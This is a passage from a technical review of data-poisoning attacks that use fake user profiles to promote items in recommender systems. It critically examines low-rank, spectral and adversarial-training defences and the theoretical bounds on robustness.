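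This differs from cutting the rank of the whole matrix. Each patch keeps its own set of patterns, so the reassembled matrix can have full rank even if every patch has a low one. Dividing the matrix also breaks up any coordination among the fake users. If the rows are in random order, a patch with 100 users contains one of the 131 fakes on average. In the whole matrix, the visits of all 131 to the same five target places form a full block with a strength of √(131 × 5), or about 25.6, not counting the fillers. Within a patch, that pattern shrinks to one user's visit to one place, which looks the same as an honest visit.

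Entezari and Papalexakis do not state the order of the rows, which matters here. If they appended the fake users below the genuine ones, some patches would consist almost entirely of fake users. Low-rank approximation would then tend to keep what those users share, including the target items, and drop the filler items that differ between them. That could also weaken the attack, by removing the visits that connect the targets to genuine users' tastes, but it would have little to do with the attack being faint.

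Their remaining method leaves the training data alone and changes the embeddings afterwards. Let A contain the learned user embeddings and B the item embeddings, one per row, and let Uₖ and Vₖ contain the user and item sides of the k strongest patterns in the attacked matrix. The method replaces the embeddings by

A′ = UₖUₖᵀA and B′ = VₖVₖᵀB

Multiplying by UₖUₖᵀ projects each column of A onto the space spanned by the k user patterns and removes the rest. The other product does the same for items. The recommender makes its predictions from A′ and B′. Since no rebuilt ratings enter the training, this separates the effect of dropping weak directions from the effect of filling blank cells.

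The directions still come from attacked data. In the earlier example with a popular item P and a target T, the strongest item pattern after the attack was (0.995, 0.099). A rank-1 projection would therefore set T's embedding to about a tenth of P's, whatever the model had learned, so every user predicted to like P would also get a positive score for T.

### Results on Gowalla

For the Gowalla experiments, Entezari and Papalexakis used the attack by Tang and colleagues, with 131 fake users and popular items as targets. The recommender was a weighted matrix factorization model, the same type that the attacker used as a surrogate. All figures below are for recommendation lists of 50 items.

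| Defence | Target hit ratio, clean | Target hit ratio, attacked | Target recall, clean | Target recall, attacked | Overall recall, clean | Overall recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1021 | 0.1415 | 0.0207 | 0.0261 | 0.2895 | 0.2884 |
| Patches of 100, rank 90 | 0.1105 | 0.1138 | 0.0241 | 0.0260 | 0.2893 | 0.2889 |
| Patches of 300, rank 80 | 0.0987 | 0.1091 | 0.0216 | 0.0253 | 0.2855 | 0.2838 |
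| Patches of 150, rank 20 | 0.1092 | 0.1004 | 0.0238 | 0.0236 | 0.2609 | 0.2601 |
| Whole matrix, rank 3,500 | 0.0963 | 0.1029 | 0.0209 | 0.0236 | 0.2500 | 0.2468 |
| Whole matrix, rank 5,000 | 0.1049 | 0.1226 | 0.0231 | 0.0278 | 0.2866 | 0.2866 |

The attack adds 3.9 percentage points to the target hit ratio without a defence and changes it by between −0.9 and +1.8 points with one. By this measure, all five settings do more than make the targets less visible in general, as a defence should. Patches of 300 at rank 80 come within a tenth of a point of the classifier (0.1095) that Entezari and Papalexakis trained on labelled examples of the fakes, which a rank cut does not need.

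The loss of accuracy varies widely across settings. Truncating the whole matrix to rank 3,500 loses about 14% of overall recall, and using patches of 150 at rank 20 loses about 10%. The other three settings lose between 0 and 2%. As expected, truncating the whole matrix to rank 5,000 preserves more accuracy than rank 3,500 but leaves more of the promotion in place.

The setting that looks best is the hardest to explain. Patches of 100 at rank 90 lower the target hit ratio under attack from 0.1415 to 0.1138 at almost no cost. A patch of 100 by 100 has at most 100 patterns, so the cut can remove ten at most. In Gowalla it would usually remove none. About 0.29% of the matrix contains visits, which comes to 29 visits per patch, or 23 once a fifth of the data is set aside for testing. A matrix with 23 non-zero entries cannot have a rank above 23, so a cut at rank 90 returns it unchanged. Only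 a patch in which more than 90 users and more than 90 places have visits could change at all, and such patches should be rare unless the matrix is sorted by activity. (In the other two patch settings the rank is low enough for the cut to alter many patches.)

Overall recall was 0.2893 with the defence and 0.2895 without it, as expected if the data are nearly identical. The drop in the target hit ratio would then need another cause, and random variation between training runs is an obvious candidate. On clean data, the same setting raised the target hit ratio by 0.8 points. Entezari and Papalexakis give one figure per setting and no spread, whereas Tang and colleagues trained each victim model four times from different starting values and reported the spread. The calculation would not apply if each patch were a strip of 100 users across all 14,000 places, because the cut would then remove ten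 patterns out of 100. Even that would be a very mild cut to have such a large effect.

Target recall is presumably the share of the five targets that appears in a user's list, averaged over users. Under attack it is 0.0261 without a defence and 0.0260 with patches of 100, so by this measure the defence achieved nothing. At rank 5,000 it rises to 0.0278. The hit ratio can fall while recall stays the same if the recommender shows the same number of targets to fewer people. If recall is defined as above, multiplying it by five gives the average number of target placements per user. With patches of 100, the attacked system makes 130 placements per 1,000 users, and they reach 114 of those users.

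Without a defence, the same calculation gives about 131 placements per 1,000 users, but the reported hit ratio implies that 142 users were reached. This is impossible, because each user reached needs at least one placement. No other row in the table has this problem, but this row defines how strong the attack was. One of the two figures is wrong, or Entezari and Papalexakis computed them on a different basis, such as separate runs.

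If the hit ratio of 0.1415 is correct, the target recall must have been at least 0.0283, and all five settings lowered it slightly. Tang and colleagues measured a hit ratio of 0.1405 for the same kind of model, which supports this reading. If the recall is correct instead, the hit ratio was at most 0.1305. The attack would then have added no more than 2.8 points, and the cut at rank 5,000 would have removed less than one point.

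The choice of settings also makes the results look better than an operator could expect. Entezari and Papalexakis say that they report settings that helped reduce the target hit ratio while maintaining overall performance, but they do not say how many others they tried. An operator cannot choose a patch size and rank this way, because calculating the target hit ratio requires already knowing which items are the targets.

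Part of the benefit might come simply from changing the system the attacker had prepared for. Tang and colleagues tested their profiles on several recommenders without any defence. In neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the inner product with a neural network, the hit ratio of popular targets rose only from 0.1177 to 0.1254, or 0.8 percentage points. The attack had a larger effect than this after two of the five rank cuts. A change of system does not always help the defender, since the same profiles did more harm in some other recommenders than in the surrogate's own type. Still, a recommender trained on a rebuilt matrix also differs from the one the attacker optimised against. Comparing the rebuilt matrix with an equally large but unrelated change to the training data would show how much this difference matters.

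The effect of an attack is hard to isolate when the target items are popular, because about 10% of users are recommended one of them even without an attack. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023), which studies a different defence, uses target items that are recommended to nobody before the attack, so any later exposure must come from the fake users. The less visited places in Tang and colleagues' experiments are nearly as suitable, with a hit ratio of 0.0005 before the attack. Entezari and Papalexakis list four popularity groups but report results only for the most popular one.

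### Results on MovieLens

On MovieLens 100K, Entezari and Papalexakis combined the two attacks by adding 250 fake users, half from each method. They reduced patches of size 200 to rank 50. The recommender was again weighted matrix factorization, with lists of ten films. Each hit ratio corresponds to a whole number of the 943 genuine users, and the table shows these counts beside the ratios.

| Attack | Target hit ratio, no defence | Users reached | Target hit ratio, with defence | Users reached |
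|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1432 | 135 | 0.1697 | 160 |
| Christakopoulou and Banerjee | 0.1505 | 142 | 0.1241 | 117 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.1824 | 172 | 0.1654 | 156 |
| Both | 0.2354 | 222 | 0.1569 | 148 |

Entezari and Papalexakis report the fall from 0.2354 to 0.1569 in their abstract. The combined attack brings a target to 87 more users, but with the defence in place the total is only 13 above the clean, undefended figure.

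In the clean run, however, where there is no attack, the defence itself raises the number of users who see a target from 135 to 160. This increase of 25 is more than three times the increase of seven achieved by Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack. An operator who applied this cut permanently would therefore promote the target films even when no one was attacking. The published figures are not enough to determine which films gain in this way or whether others lose.

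With the defence on, all three attacks also leave the targets with fewer viewers than no attack does. The attack by Christakopoulou and Banerjee lowers the number from 160 to 117. There is no obvious reason why fake users who favour a film should make it less visible, so this difference of 43 users may indicate how much the results vary between runs. The fall of 74 users in the headline case is larger, but not by enough for a single run to be conclusive.

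The defence lowers overall accuracy somewhat. On clean data, the share of users who receive at least one of their hidden films falls from 0.8293 to 0.8006, a difference of 27 users. Entezari and Papalexakis describe overall performance as preserved, and under the combined attack the defended system does score 0.8293, the same as the undefended system on clean data. But the undefended system scores 0.8452 under the same attack. Adding 250 fake users apparently improved the recommendations for everyone else, which again shows that overall accuracy reveals little about an attack.

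The combined MovieLens attack also used far more fakes than the small minority the defence was meant for. They amounted to 27% of the genuine users, compared with 1% on Gowalla. The result may mean that the defence can handle many more fakes than its rationale implies, or that something other than faintness is responsible. The table also does not show whether the two methods reinforce each other. Together they add 87 users and separately only 7 and 37, but Entezari and Papalexakis give the number of fakes only for the combined attack, which may have used more of them.

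### Did the filled-in ratings cause the gain?

Entezari and Papalexakis tested whether the new values in blank cells could explain the improvement, using MovieLens and the attack by Christakopoulou and Banerjee. The recommender was *probabilistic matrix factorization*, which fits embeddings to the known ratings and treats the errors as random noise. They tried several embedding lengths up to 120 and measured overall recall in lists of ten.

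They first cut the whole matrix at ranks from 10 to 200 before training. Recall improved at ranks up to 120 and then dropped, which they attribute to adversarial components that enter at the higher ranks. But they also report that the cut helped on clean data up to rank 120. Clean data contains no adversarial components, so that gain must have another source, such as the new values in blank cells or the removal of chance variation in which users rated which items. The same source could explain the gain on attacked data.

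To separate the two effects, they left the existing entries of the attacked matrix unchanged and filled its blank cells with values from the rebuilt matrix in stages, from none to all. At each stage they trained the recommender and measured recall with and without projecting the embeddings onto the strongest patterns. The paper reports results for patterns from SVDs of rank 50 and 150, and Entezari's thesis adds ranks 100 and 200.

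| | No new ratings | All new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings as learned | Starting point | No change at ranks 50 and 100, higher recall at 150 and 200 |
| Embeddings projected | Slightly higher recall | Much higher recall |

Entezari and Papalexakis conclude that projection contributes much more than the new ratings do, but also that neither has a significant effect alone and that the large improvement comes from using both. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the results fit the second better. Projection without new ratings brings only a slight improvement, so most of the gain depends on the new ratings.

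The slight improvement shows that filled-in ratings are not the whole explanation. Entezari and Papalexakis also conclude that the projection discards adversarial components. To support this, they would have to show that projection helps more on attacked data than on clean data, but they report the projection experiments only for attacked data. Projecting embeddings onto strong patterns smooths them, which could improve recall in the same way even if every user were genuine.

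Recall is also the wrong measure of a defence against promotion attacks, since such an attack can succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes. In the MovieLens table for weighted matrix factorization, the attack by Christakopoulou and Banerjee lowered the overall hit ratio only from 0.8293 to 0.8271, a difference of two users, leaving little accuracy for a defence to restore. No experiment in the paper measures the target hit ratio after projection, so it remains unknown whether projection reduces promotion.

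Another experiment in Entezari's thesis supports the same conclusion. Entezari took fake profiles from various stages of the generative adversarial network's training and added them to the data without first adjusting them to serve an attack goal. The recommender's recall and precision hardly depended on which stage the profiles came from. *Adversarial Recommendation* describes the network's earliest profiles as noise and its later ones as close to real users. If noise and convincing imitations have nearly the same effect on recall, then a change in recall is poor evidence of what a defence did to the fake profiles.

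### Claims made since

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared since 2022, but other researchers have cited the defence as established. In the literature review of *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Stefanopoulos, Chatterjee and Zehmakan (2025) cite the paper and state that low-rank defences have proved effective against poisoning and *model extraction*, in which an outsider sends a system many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it. Entezari and Papalexakis did not test their defence against model extraction. The defence changes the data a recommender learns from, and nothing in their results indicates that it would make the finished recommender harder to copy.

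Entezari's abstract also claims more than the experiments show. It describes a common finding that attacks on graphs, images and recommender systems all appear in the high ranks of the data, meaning its weak patterns. In the chapter on recommenders, Entezari warns that better performance after reducing the rank does not prove this, and presents the projection experiments as the missing evidence. Those experiments would need a clean-data comparison and a target hit ratio to support the claim.

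## Limiting the rank of learned embeddings

The defences described so far change the data before training or the embeddings afterwards. A recommender can also be low-rank by design, most simply by using a small embedding size d. Some models learn no embeddings and compute their predictions directly from a truncated SVD. Graph recommenders have a milder effect, shrinking weak patterns without removing them.

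A graph recommender treats users and items as nodes and each click as a link. A pattern over the nodes is *smooth* if linked nodes have similar values. LightGCN, a widely used graph recommender, repeatedly replaces each embedding with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings, which preserves smooth patterns and shrinks abrupt ones. The weights come from a normalised matrix R̃, in which the entry for each click is 1/√(the user's clicks × the item's clicks). The singular values of R̃ lie between 0 and 1, and each step multiplies a pattern by its singular value. LightGCN then averages the initial embeddings and those produced by each step. With three steps, a pattern with singular value 1 keeps its full strength, one with 0.5 keeps about 47%, and one near 0 keeps 25%. GF-CF, another graph model, includes a filter that keeps the smoothest patterns and removes the rest.

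### A recommender made from a truncated SVD

In *SVD-AE* (2024), Hong, Choi and colleagues built a recommender that consists of little more than a rank cut. They look for a table of weights B that makes R̃B as close as possible to the original matrix of clicks, R. Solving for B with only the m strongest patterns of R̃ gives the predictions

R̂ = R̃ · VΣ⁺Qᵀ · R

Q and V hold the user and item sides of those patterns, and Σ⁺ holds the reciprocals of their singular values. Since R̃V equals QΣ, the formula shortens to

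R̂ = QQᵀR

This is the same kind of projection that Entezari and Papalexakis applied to learned embeddings, but applied to the clicks. Without the normalisation, it would be exactly the truncated SVD of R.

Hong and colleagues set m to 4% of the number of users or items, whichever is smaller. That gives 148 patterns for the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M. On clean data, SVD-AE had the highest score for lists of ten on all four datasets, ahead of eight other models by 0.03 to 0.64 percentage points. They accept that such gains are often incremental and put more weight on speed. SVD-AE took under three seconds to compute on MovieLens 1M, while LightGCN took 2.4 hours to train.

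They also varied the rank from 1% to 20% on Gowalla and on Yelp2018, a dataset about local businesses. As the rank grew, the predictions came steadily closer to the recorded clicks, but accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell. The 4% rule would keep 524 patterns of the Gowalla matrix that Entezari and Papalexakis used, yet they lost 14% of overall recall even when they kept 3,500. The two results are compatible because SVD-AE uses the rebuilt table as its predictions, while Entezari and Papalexakis trained another model on theirs, which compressed the data a second time.

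To test robustness, Hong and colleagues added random clicks to Gowalla and Yelp2018, equal to 0.5% to 5% of the dataset. SVD-AE kept the highest accuracy at every level. Ordinary matrix factorization and LightGCN lost noticeably more accuracy.

Low rank is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Matrix factorization and LightGCN also have low rank, since they predict from short embeddings, and they were among the worst affected models. EASE, a full-rank model that learns weights between items, stayed fairly stable without any reduction in rank.

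More importantly, random noise differs from an attack because random clicks promote no particular item and the people behind them do not coordinate. Hong and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which an attack can leave unchanged, so their experiment provides no evidence about item promotion.

The normalised matrix makes the difference between noise and an attack easy to calculate. Suppose s fake users all click the same c targets. Each fake user has a clicks in total, and each target has b clicks in total. Dividing the block's usual singular value √(sc) by √(ab) gives

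√( (c/a) × (s/b) )

Here c/a is the share of the fakes' clicks that go to the targets, and s/b is the share of the targets' clicks that come from fakes. The attack's strength depends only on these shares, so a small attack can be as strong as a large one.

For the 131 fakes on Gowalla, with 50 visits each and five average places as targets, the strength is √(0.10 × 0.77), or about 0.28. A single random click between a user and an item with 40 clicks each has a strength of 0.025. Two fake users who click the same two new items and nothing else reach the maximum of 1. Almost any rank cutoff would keep their pattern, though such disconnected fakes promote nothing. When the fakes' clicks overlap with honest ones, these values are again only a rule of thumb.

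### Steep and flat spectra

Two models with the same embedding size d can differ in how evenly their embeddings spread across the available directions. The *singular-value spectrum* of a table containing all user and item embeddings is the list of its d singular values from largest to smallest. The spectrum is steep if it has a few large values and many small ones, and flat if its values are similar in size.

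For embeddings with four numbers, the spectrum might be steep, such as 9, 3, 3, 1, or flat, such as 5, 5, 5, 5. The squares add up to 100 in both cases, but the strongest direction accounts for 81% of the total in the steep spectrum and 25% in the flat one. Dividing the total by the largest square gives the *stable rank*, a rough count of the directions that matter. It is 1.2 for the steep spectrum and 4 for the flat one, although both embedding tables have rank 4.

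The strongest direction often reflects popularity. Many recommenders train with *Bayesian Personalized Ranking* (BPR), which raises the score of an item i that user u clicked above the score of an item j that the user did not click, by minimising

−log sigmoid(zᵤ·zᵢ − zᵤ·zⱼ)

The sigmoid function turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) describes how, with this function, each click pulls an item towards the user who made it, so popular items are pulled more often and move further in a shared direction. However, *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) notes that the match between popularity and the strongest singular pattern can be weak when item popularity does not follow a power law.

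The spectrum can also steepen without users becoming more alike. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) points out that this happens when all user embeddings shift by the same vector, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the spectrum would distinguish such a shift from users becoming more alike.

### How contrastive training flattens the spectrum

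BPR training tends to produce a steep spectrum that leaves little room for unpopular items. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) explains that users and popular items cluster because training so often pulls them together. Unpopular items mostly serve as the unclicked example j, so training pushes them away. Attackers usually target these items.

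*Graph contrastive learning* adds another goal to a graph recommender. It makes two slightly altered versions of every embedding, for instance by dropping some links, and trains the two versions of the same node to be similar and those of different nodes to be dissimilar. With all vectors scaled to length one, the loss for node p is

−log [ exp(z′ₚ·z″ₚ/τ) / Σₙ exp(z′ₚ·z″ₙ/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs. The denominator pushes each node away from all the others. Vectors can spread out like this only by using many directions, which flattens the spectrum.

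Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, try to prove the connection. With τ = 1 and N nodes, they derive the bound

total loss < N · max(σ′ⱼσ″ⱼ) − Σ σ′ⱼσ″ⱼ + N log N

If the two versions are identical, the sum in the middle is fixed at N, so the bound is lowest when the largest singular value is as small as possible. This happens when all the singular values are equal.

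They then treat lowering the loss as equivalent to lowering the bound, which does not follow. The bound is also very loose. DouBan is a collection of film ratings with 39,652 users and items in total. With 128-dimensional embeddings, even a perfectly flat spectrum leaves its bound at about 319 per node, while the loss can never exceed about 13 per node, whatever the spectrum.

Wang and colleagues compared LightGCN with contrastively trained versions on the DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla datasets. The singular values of LightGCN's embeddings dropped sharply after the first few, but with contrastive training they declined gradually on all three datasets. When the researchers injected fake users with random filler items, the target items gained more exposure in the contrastive models than in plain LightGCN, while overall recall held steady.

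Their explanation is that a more even spread puts unpopular items, including the targets, closer to more users. This is plausible, but contrastive training changes more than the spectrum, so the comparison does not isolate flatness as the cause. If the explanation is right, a steep spectrum resists promotion mainly by keeping all unpopular items out of users' recommendation lists, including new products from honest sellers.

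### An attack on the spectrum and a defence that uses it

Wang and colleagues' attack, CLeaR, deliberately flattens the spectrum further. It uses nested optimisation, as Tang and colleagues' attack does, and the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. The attacker maximises

L_D + α · L_R

L_R rises when a target's score climbs relative to the lowest-ranked item in a user's list. L_D rises when the strongest direction in the embeddings becomes weaker. Computing a full SVD in every round would be slow and numerically unstable, so the attack estimates the strongest direction by multiplying a random vector by ZᵀZ, where Z is the embedding table. That step stretches the random vector most along the strongest pattern. After each round, every fake user clicks the items whose embeddings are closest to his own, along with the targets. (The published algorithm says to minimise the sum,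 which would reverse both aims and is presumably a slip.)

The defence, *Spectral Irregularity Mitigation* (SIM), is based on the idea that most genuine items lie close to the space spanned by the strongest patterns in the item embeddings. A target item that fake users have connected to an unnatural range of people should not fit into that space. After each round of training, SIM computes a rank-k SVD of the item embeddings and measures each item's *reconstruction error*, the distance between its embedding and its rank-k approximation. It flags items whose error is at least γ standard deviations above the average. In the next round, an extra penalty lowers the similarity between each flagged item and the users closest to it.

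SIM keeps the part of the embedding that a low-rank approximation would discard and uses its size as a warning sign.

Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on four contrastive models, with ten unpopular targets and fake users equal to 1% of genuine users. CLeaR achieved the highest target hit ratio in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best attack by 3% to 26%. The table shows CLeaR's results for 50-item lists on XSimGCL, a model that creates the altered versions by perturbing the embeddings directly.

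| Dataset | Genuine users | Target hit ratio, no defence | Target hit ratio, with SIM | Overall recall, no defence | Overall recall, with SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 2,831 | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| Epinions | 46,846 | 1.64% | 1.44% | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Gowalla | 18,737 | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.188 | 0.194 |

SIM removed the promotion on DouBan and about four fifths of it on Gowalla, with no loss of recall. On Epinions it removed only about an eighth. Wang and colleagues suggest that in such sparse data the penalty may break rare but genuine connections between users and items.

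The attack is surprisingly weak in absolute terms. If the hit ratio is the share of genuine users who see a target, 187 fake users on Gowalla reached about 28 people, and 28 fake users on DouBan reached about ten. Tang and colleagues reached a far larger share, 1.8%, with unpopular targets on a different version of Gowalla. The vulnerability Wang and colleagues describe is therefore relative, and the drop to zero on DouBan involves very few users.

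Their experiments on the parts of SIM are more informative about the subspace idea. When they deleted every flagged item and retrained, the target hit ratio fell to zero on all three datasets, so the flags must have covered the targets that mattered. But overall recall was 13% lower than with the full defence on DouBan, 10% lower on Gowalla and 6% lower on Epinions, so many flagged items must have been ones that honest users wanted. At γ = 1, one of the settings they used, normally distributed errors would put about 16% of items over the threshold. On DouBan that is roughly 5,800 items, of which ten are targets. When they applied the penalty to 500 randomly chosen unpopular items instead of the flagged ones, the hit ratio barely changed, so the flags do guide the penalty to the right items.

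This is some of the more direct support for the hope that an attack lies outside the strongest patterns, but it comes only from contrastive models. Wang and colleagues argue that in an ordinary model the strongest direction dominates so much that many genuine items also fit the leading space poorly, so the targets no longer stand out. The defence thus depends on the same flat spectrum that they hold responsible for the vulnerability. They also compared the targets with other items under attack, not with the same targets on clean data, which does not rule out that unpopular items have larger errors even without an attack. None of the six attacks tried to keep the targets' reconstruction error low.

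### Worst-case changes to the embeddings

Anelli and colleagues ran their perturbation tests on matrix factorization with 64-dimensional embeddings, using MovieLens 1M and listening records from the music service Last.fm. They also tested a version trained with *adversarial personalized ranking*, which He, He and colleagues (2018) introduced. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes this training as a game in which one player picks the perturbation that raises the BPR loss most and the other adjusts the embeddings to lower the loss despite it.

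The table shows nDCG for lists of ten on the Last.fm data, with a budget of ε = 0.5.

| Model | No perturbation | Single step | 50 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0051 |
| Adversarial training | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1106 |

After about 25 small attack steps, the ordinary model's recommendations were no better than random. Adversarial training protected well against the single-step attack used in training, but the model still lost over half its accuracy under repeated steps.

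Anelli and colleagues conclude that repeated steps do far more harm than a single step within the same budget, and that they match a single step of ε = 0.5 with only a fifth of that budget. However, the single step has a total length of ε, whereas with repeated steps ε limits the change to each of the 64 numbers separately, which allows a total length of up to 8ε. Each repeated step has a length of ε/4, so 25 of them can move the embeddings by up to 6.25ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.625, more than the single step of 0.5 whose effect they matched. Much of the apparent advantage of repeated steps may come from moving the embeddings further.

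Denser data made the models less sensitive to perturbations. In samples of MovieLens 1M with about 5% of the cells filled, perturbations applied in repeated steps reduced nDCG by 44%, and by 29% in samples with about 14% filled. Most real user-item matrices are far sparser than these samples.

Resistance to these perturbations does not reliably protect against fake users. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested adversarial training against injected profiles on Gowalla, Yelp2018 and a news dataset, using target items that nobody had seen before the attack. Compared with ordinary matrix factorization, it lowered the target hit ratio in seven of eleven cases and raised it in four. On Gowalla, the ratio fell from 0.201% to 0.034% under one optimised attack but rose from 0.148% to 0.201% under a random attack.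 Results varied considerably between runs, so some of the increases may be due to chance. A refined version, which allows larger perturbations for users with longer embedding vectors, lowered the ratio in all eleven cases, also without restricting the embeddings' rank.

### Would smaller embeddings reduce the damage?

No published study seems to have both varied the embedding size and measured how far an attack promoted its target. Anelli and colleagues kept the size at 64, and Wang and colleagues kept it at 128. Entezari and Papalexakis tried several sizes on attacked data but measured only overall recall.

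Whether smaller embeddings limit the effect of a perturbation depends partly on how the perturbation budget is defined. If an item's embedding changes by Δ, its score for user u changes by zᵤ·Δ. When the total length of Δ is at most ε, the score can change by at most ε‖zᵤ‖, whatever the embedding size. When each of the embedding's d numbers can change by up to ε, the largest possible change can be as large as ε√d‖zᵤ‖, so going from 64 numbers to 16 would halve this limit if the length of zᵤ stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical bounds contain a similar √d because they limit each number in a fake user's embedding separately. This √d results from the choice of budget and does not show that fake profiles do less harm in practice when embeddings are small.

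The closest experimental evidence concerns popularity bias. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) reports that as the embedding size shrinks, the largest singular value accounts for a greater share of the total and the model recommends popular items more. This would probably make it harder for an attacker to promote an unpopular item, but might help one that is already popular.

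In the extreme case where each embedding is a single number, a score is the user's number times the item's number, so all users with a positive number receive the same ranking, apart from items they already have. A small change in the target item's score can then decide whether it appears in the top ten for almost all of these users or almost none. Larger embeddings allow more varied rankings, so the target can reach some users' top ten without reaching the rest. Reducing the embedding size may therefore make successful attacks rarer but let each one reach more users. Testing this would require varying both the embedding size and the number of fake users.

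## What can be proved about low-rank models under fake profiles

A theorem covers every attack that meets its assumptions, not only the attacks tried in experiments. Several theorems put bounds on how far fake users can shift the predictions of a recommender built on the assumption that honest users' tastes follow a few patterns. They use different measures of this shift, and the choice of measure matters a great deal for promotion attacks.

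### How far false ratings can move the predictions

Wang and Xu analyse matrix factorization without a separate step to reduce the rank. In their model, the true ratings form a complete table Y of m items and n users, with m ≤ n and rank exactly r. Every rating lies between −h and h, so h is 2 on a five-star scale centred on three stars. The recommender receives a random sample of |Ω| ratings from the table, some of which may be false, and finds the rank-r table within the rating limits that best fits the sample.

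Their first theorem concerns the root mean square error (RMSE) between that table and Y over all cells, including the blanks. With a probability very close to 1,

RMSE ≤ e_seen + e_all + C · h · (n · r · log n / |Ω|)^(1/4)

Here e_seen is the root mean square of the falsifications in the visible cells, and e_all is the same quantity for the whole table. The last term accounts for the error from guessing the blank cells. C is a constant that does not depend on the data, and the theorem does not specify its value.

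The proof uses the fact that Y has rank r and differs from the visible ratings only by the falsifications. The best-fitting table of rank r must fit those ratings at least as well as Y does, which limits its error on the visible cells. Wang and Xu then show that, for all tables of rank r at once, the error on a large random sample is close to the error on the full table. A table with few patterns has little freedom to fit the sample while being wrong elsewhere, so the last term shrinks as the rank falls.

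The last term contains a fourth root, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many ratings. For MovieLens 100K, n is 1,682, the longer side of the table, and at rank 10 the term is about 1.06 · C · h. Two tables within the rating limits cannot differ by an RMSE of more than 2h, so the theorem's bound is uninformative on this dataset unless C is below about 1.9.

RMSE also mixes honest and fake users, although nobody needs good predictions for the fakes. The second main result therefore concerns the item patterns that the model learns. Let Δ be the difference between the learned table and Y, and let Δ⊥ be the part of it that the honest item patterns cannot reproduce. If θ is the largest angle between the honest and the learned patterns, then

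sin θ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ⊥‖ / δ

where δ is the smallest singular value that the learned table retains. This is a version of Wedin's theorem for honest tastes of rank exactly r, where the gap is as wide as it can be.

The guarantee tolerates little error when δ, the strength of the weakest pattern, is small. In the toy table of thrillers and comedies, δ = 2, so an error of strength 1.4 outside the honest patterns raises the bound to 1, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. If δ were 10, the bound would remain informative up to an error of about 7. An operator can read δ off the trained model but can't strengthen the guarantee simply by choosing a lower rank, because the theorem requires r to be the true rank of honest tastes. Any honest pattern that the model leaves out becomes part of the error.

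For an individual honest user, the tilt can grow on its way into the predictions:

length of the error ≤ (1 + 1/σ_min) · sin θ · length of the user's true ratings

σ_min measures how well the items that the user has rated distinguish the r patterns from one another. For random patterns it is about √p, where p is the share of items rated. The average MovieLens 100K user has rated about 6% of the films, which gives a factor of 5, so a tilt with a sine of 0.1 could cause an error half as large as the ratings themselves. At 1% the factor is 11. New users, who have rated least, have the weakest guarantee.

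### Targeted attacks and mass attacks

Wang and Xu apply these results to two kinds of fake profile. In a *targeted attack*, each fake profile agrees with honest tastes except on a few items, while in a *mass attack* it deviates on many. They count the average and bandwagon attacks as targeted and the random and love/hate attacks as mass attacks. Strictly, the average attack is not targeted, because its randomly drawn filler ratings all deviate a little from honest patterns.

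Suppose there are F targeted fakes with at most s targets each. The error is then at most

RMSE ≤ 4h · √(s · F / |Ω|) + the price of guessing the blanks

The first term is small because the fake profiles falsify few cells. If 50 of them attack one film in MovieLens 100K, the term is about 0.09h, or less than a fifth of a star. If the share of the table that is filled stays fixed while the number of items grows, the whole bound tends to zero. Wang and Xu conclude that matrix factorization is robust to targeted attacks, whereas nearest-neighbour methods are extremely vulnerable to them.

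Mass attackers falsify too many cells for this argument. The theorem for them instead requires that there be few of them:

F < √n / (κ² · r) × (average squared rating / h²)

κ is the ratio of the strongest honest singular value to the weakest, so it is at least 1, and the last factor is at most 1. With 13,100 users, rank 10 and κ = 1, the limit is about 11 fakes. With κ = 2 it falls to two. The main experiment on Gowalla used 131. Exceeding the limit does not prove that an attack succeeds, only that this theorem no longer promises that honest users' predictions stay acceptable.

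Real data fail the other conditions too. The share of filled cells must exceed 1/m^(1/4), which is about 16% for the 1,682 films of MovieLens 100K and 9% for a catalogue of 14,000 items. The actual share is 6% on MovieLens 100K and 0.3% on Gowalla. A table that is 1% full would need more than 100 million items to meet this condition. Each user must also rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average number of items, but some Gowalla users have as few as 15 visits, less than half the average of 42.

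Even when all the conditions hold, the promised error can be too large to mean anything. For honest users it is

RMSE ≤ C₁ · κ · h · (r³ · log n / (p³ · n))^(1/4)

With 13,100 users, a tenth of the cells filled, rank 10 and κ = 1, this comes to about 5.2 · C₁ · h, where the constant C₁ is again unknown, compared with a possible maximum of 2h.

All these theorems concern the best-fitting table, which training may not find. They also assume that the visible cells are a random sample. Fake profiles violate this assumption because attackers choose which cells to fill, and every fake profile in a promotion attack rates the target.

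### A complete promotion within a small error

The conclusion about targeted attacks depends on an average over all items. Suppose an attack on a catalogue of 10,000 items moves one item's prediction from the lowest possible value to the highest for every user and leaves all other predictions unchanged. The RMSE is then √((2h)²/10,000) = 0.02h, or 0.04 stars on a five-star scale, even though the attack has fully succeeded.

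A comparison with the bound for targeted attacks shows how little it rules out. A complete promotion of one item among m produces an RMSE of 2h/√m. The first term of the bound, 4h · √(F/|Ω|), reaches this size when

F = |Ω| / (4m)

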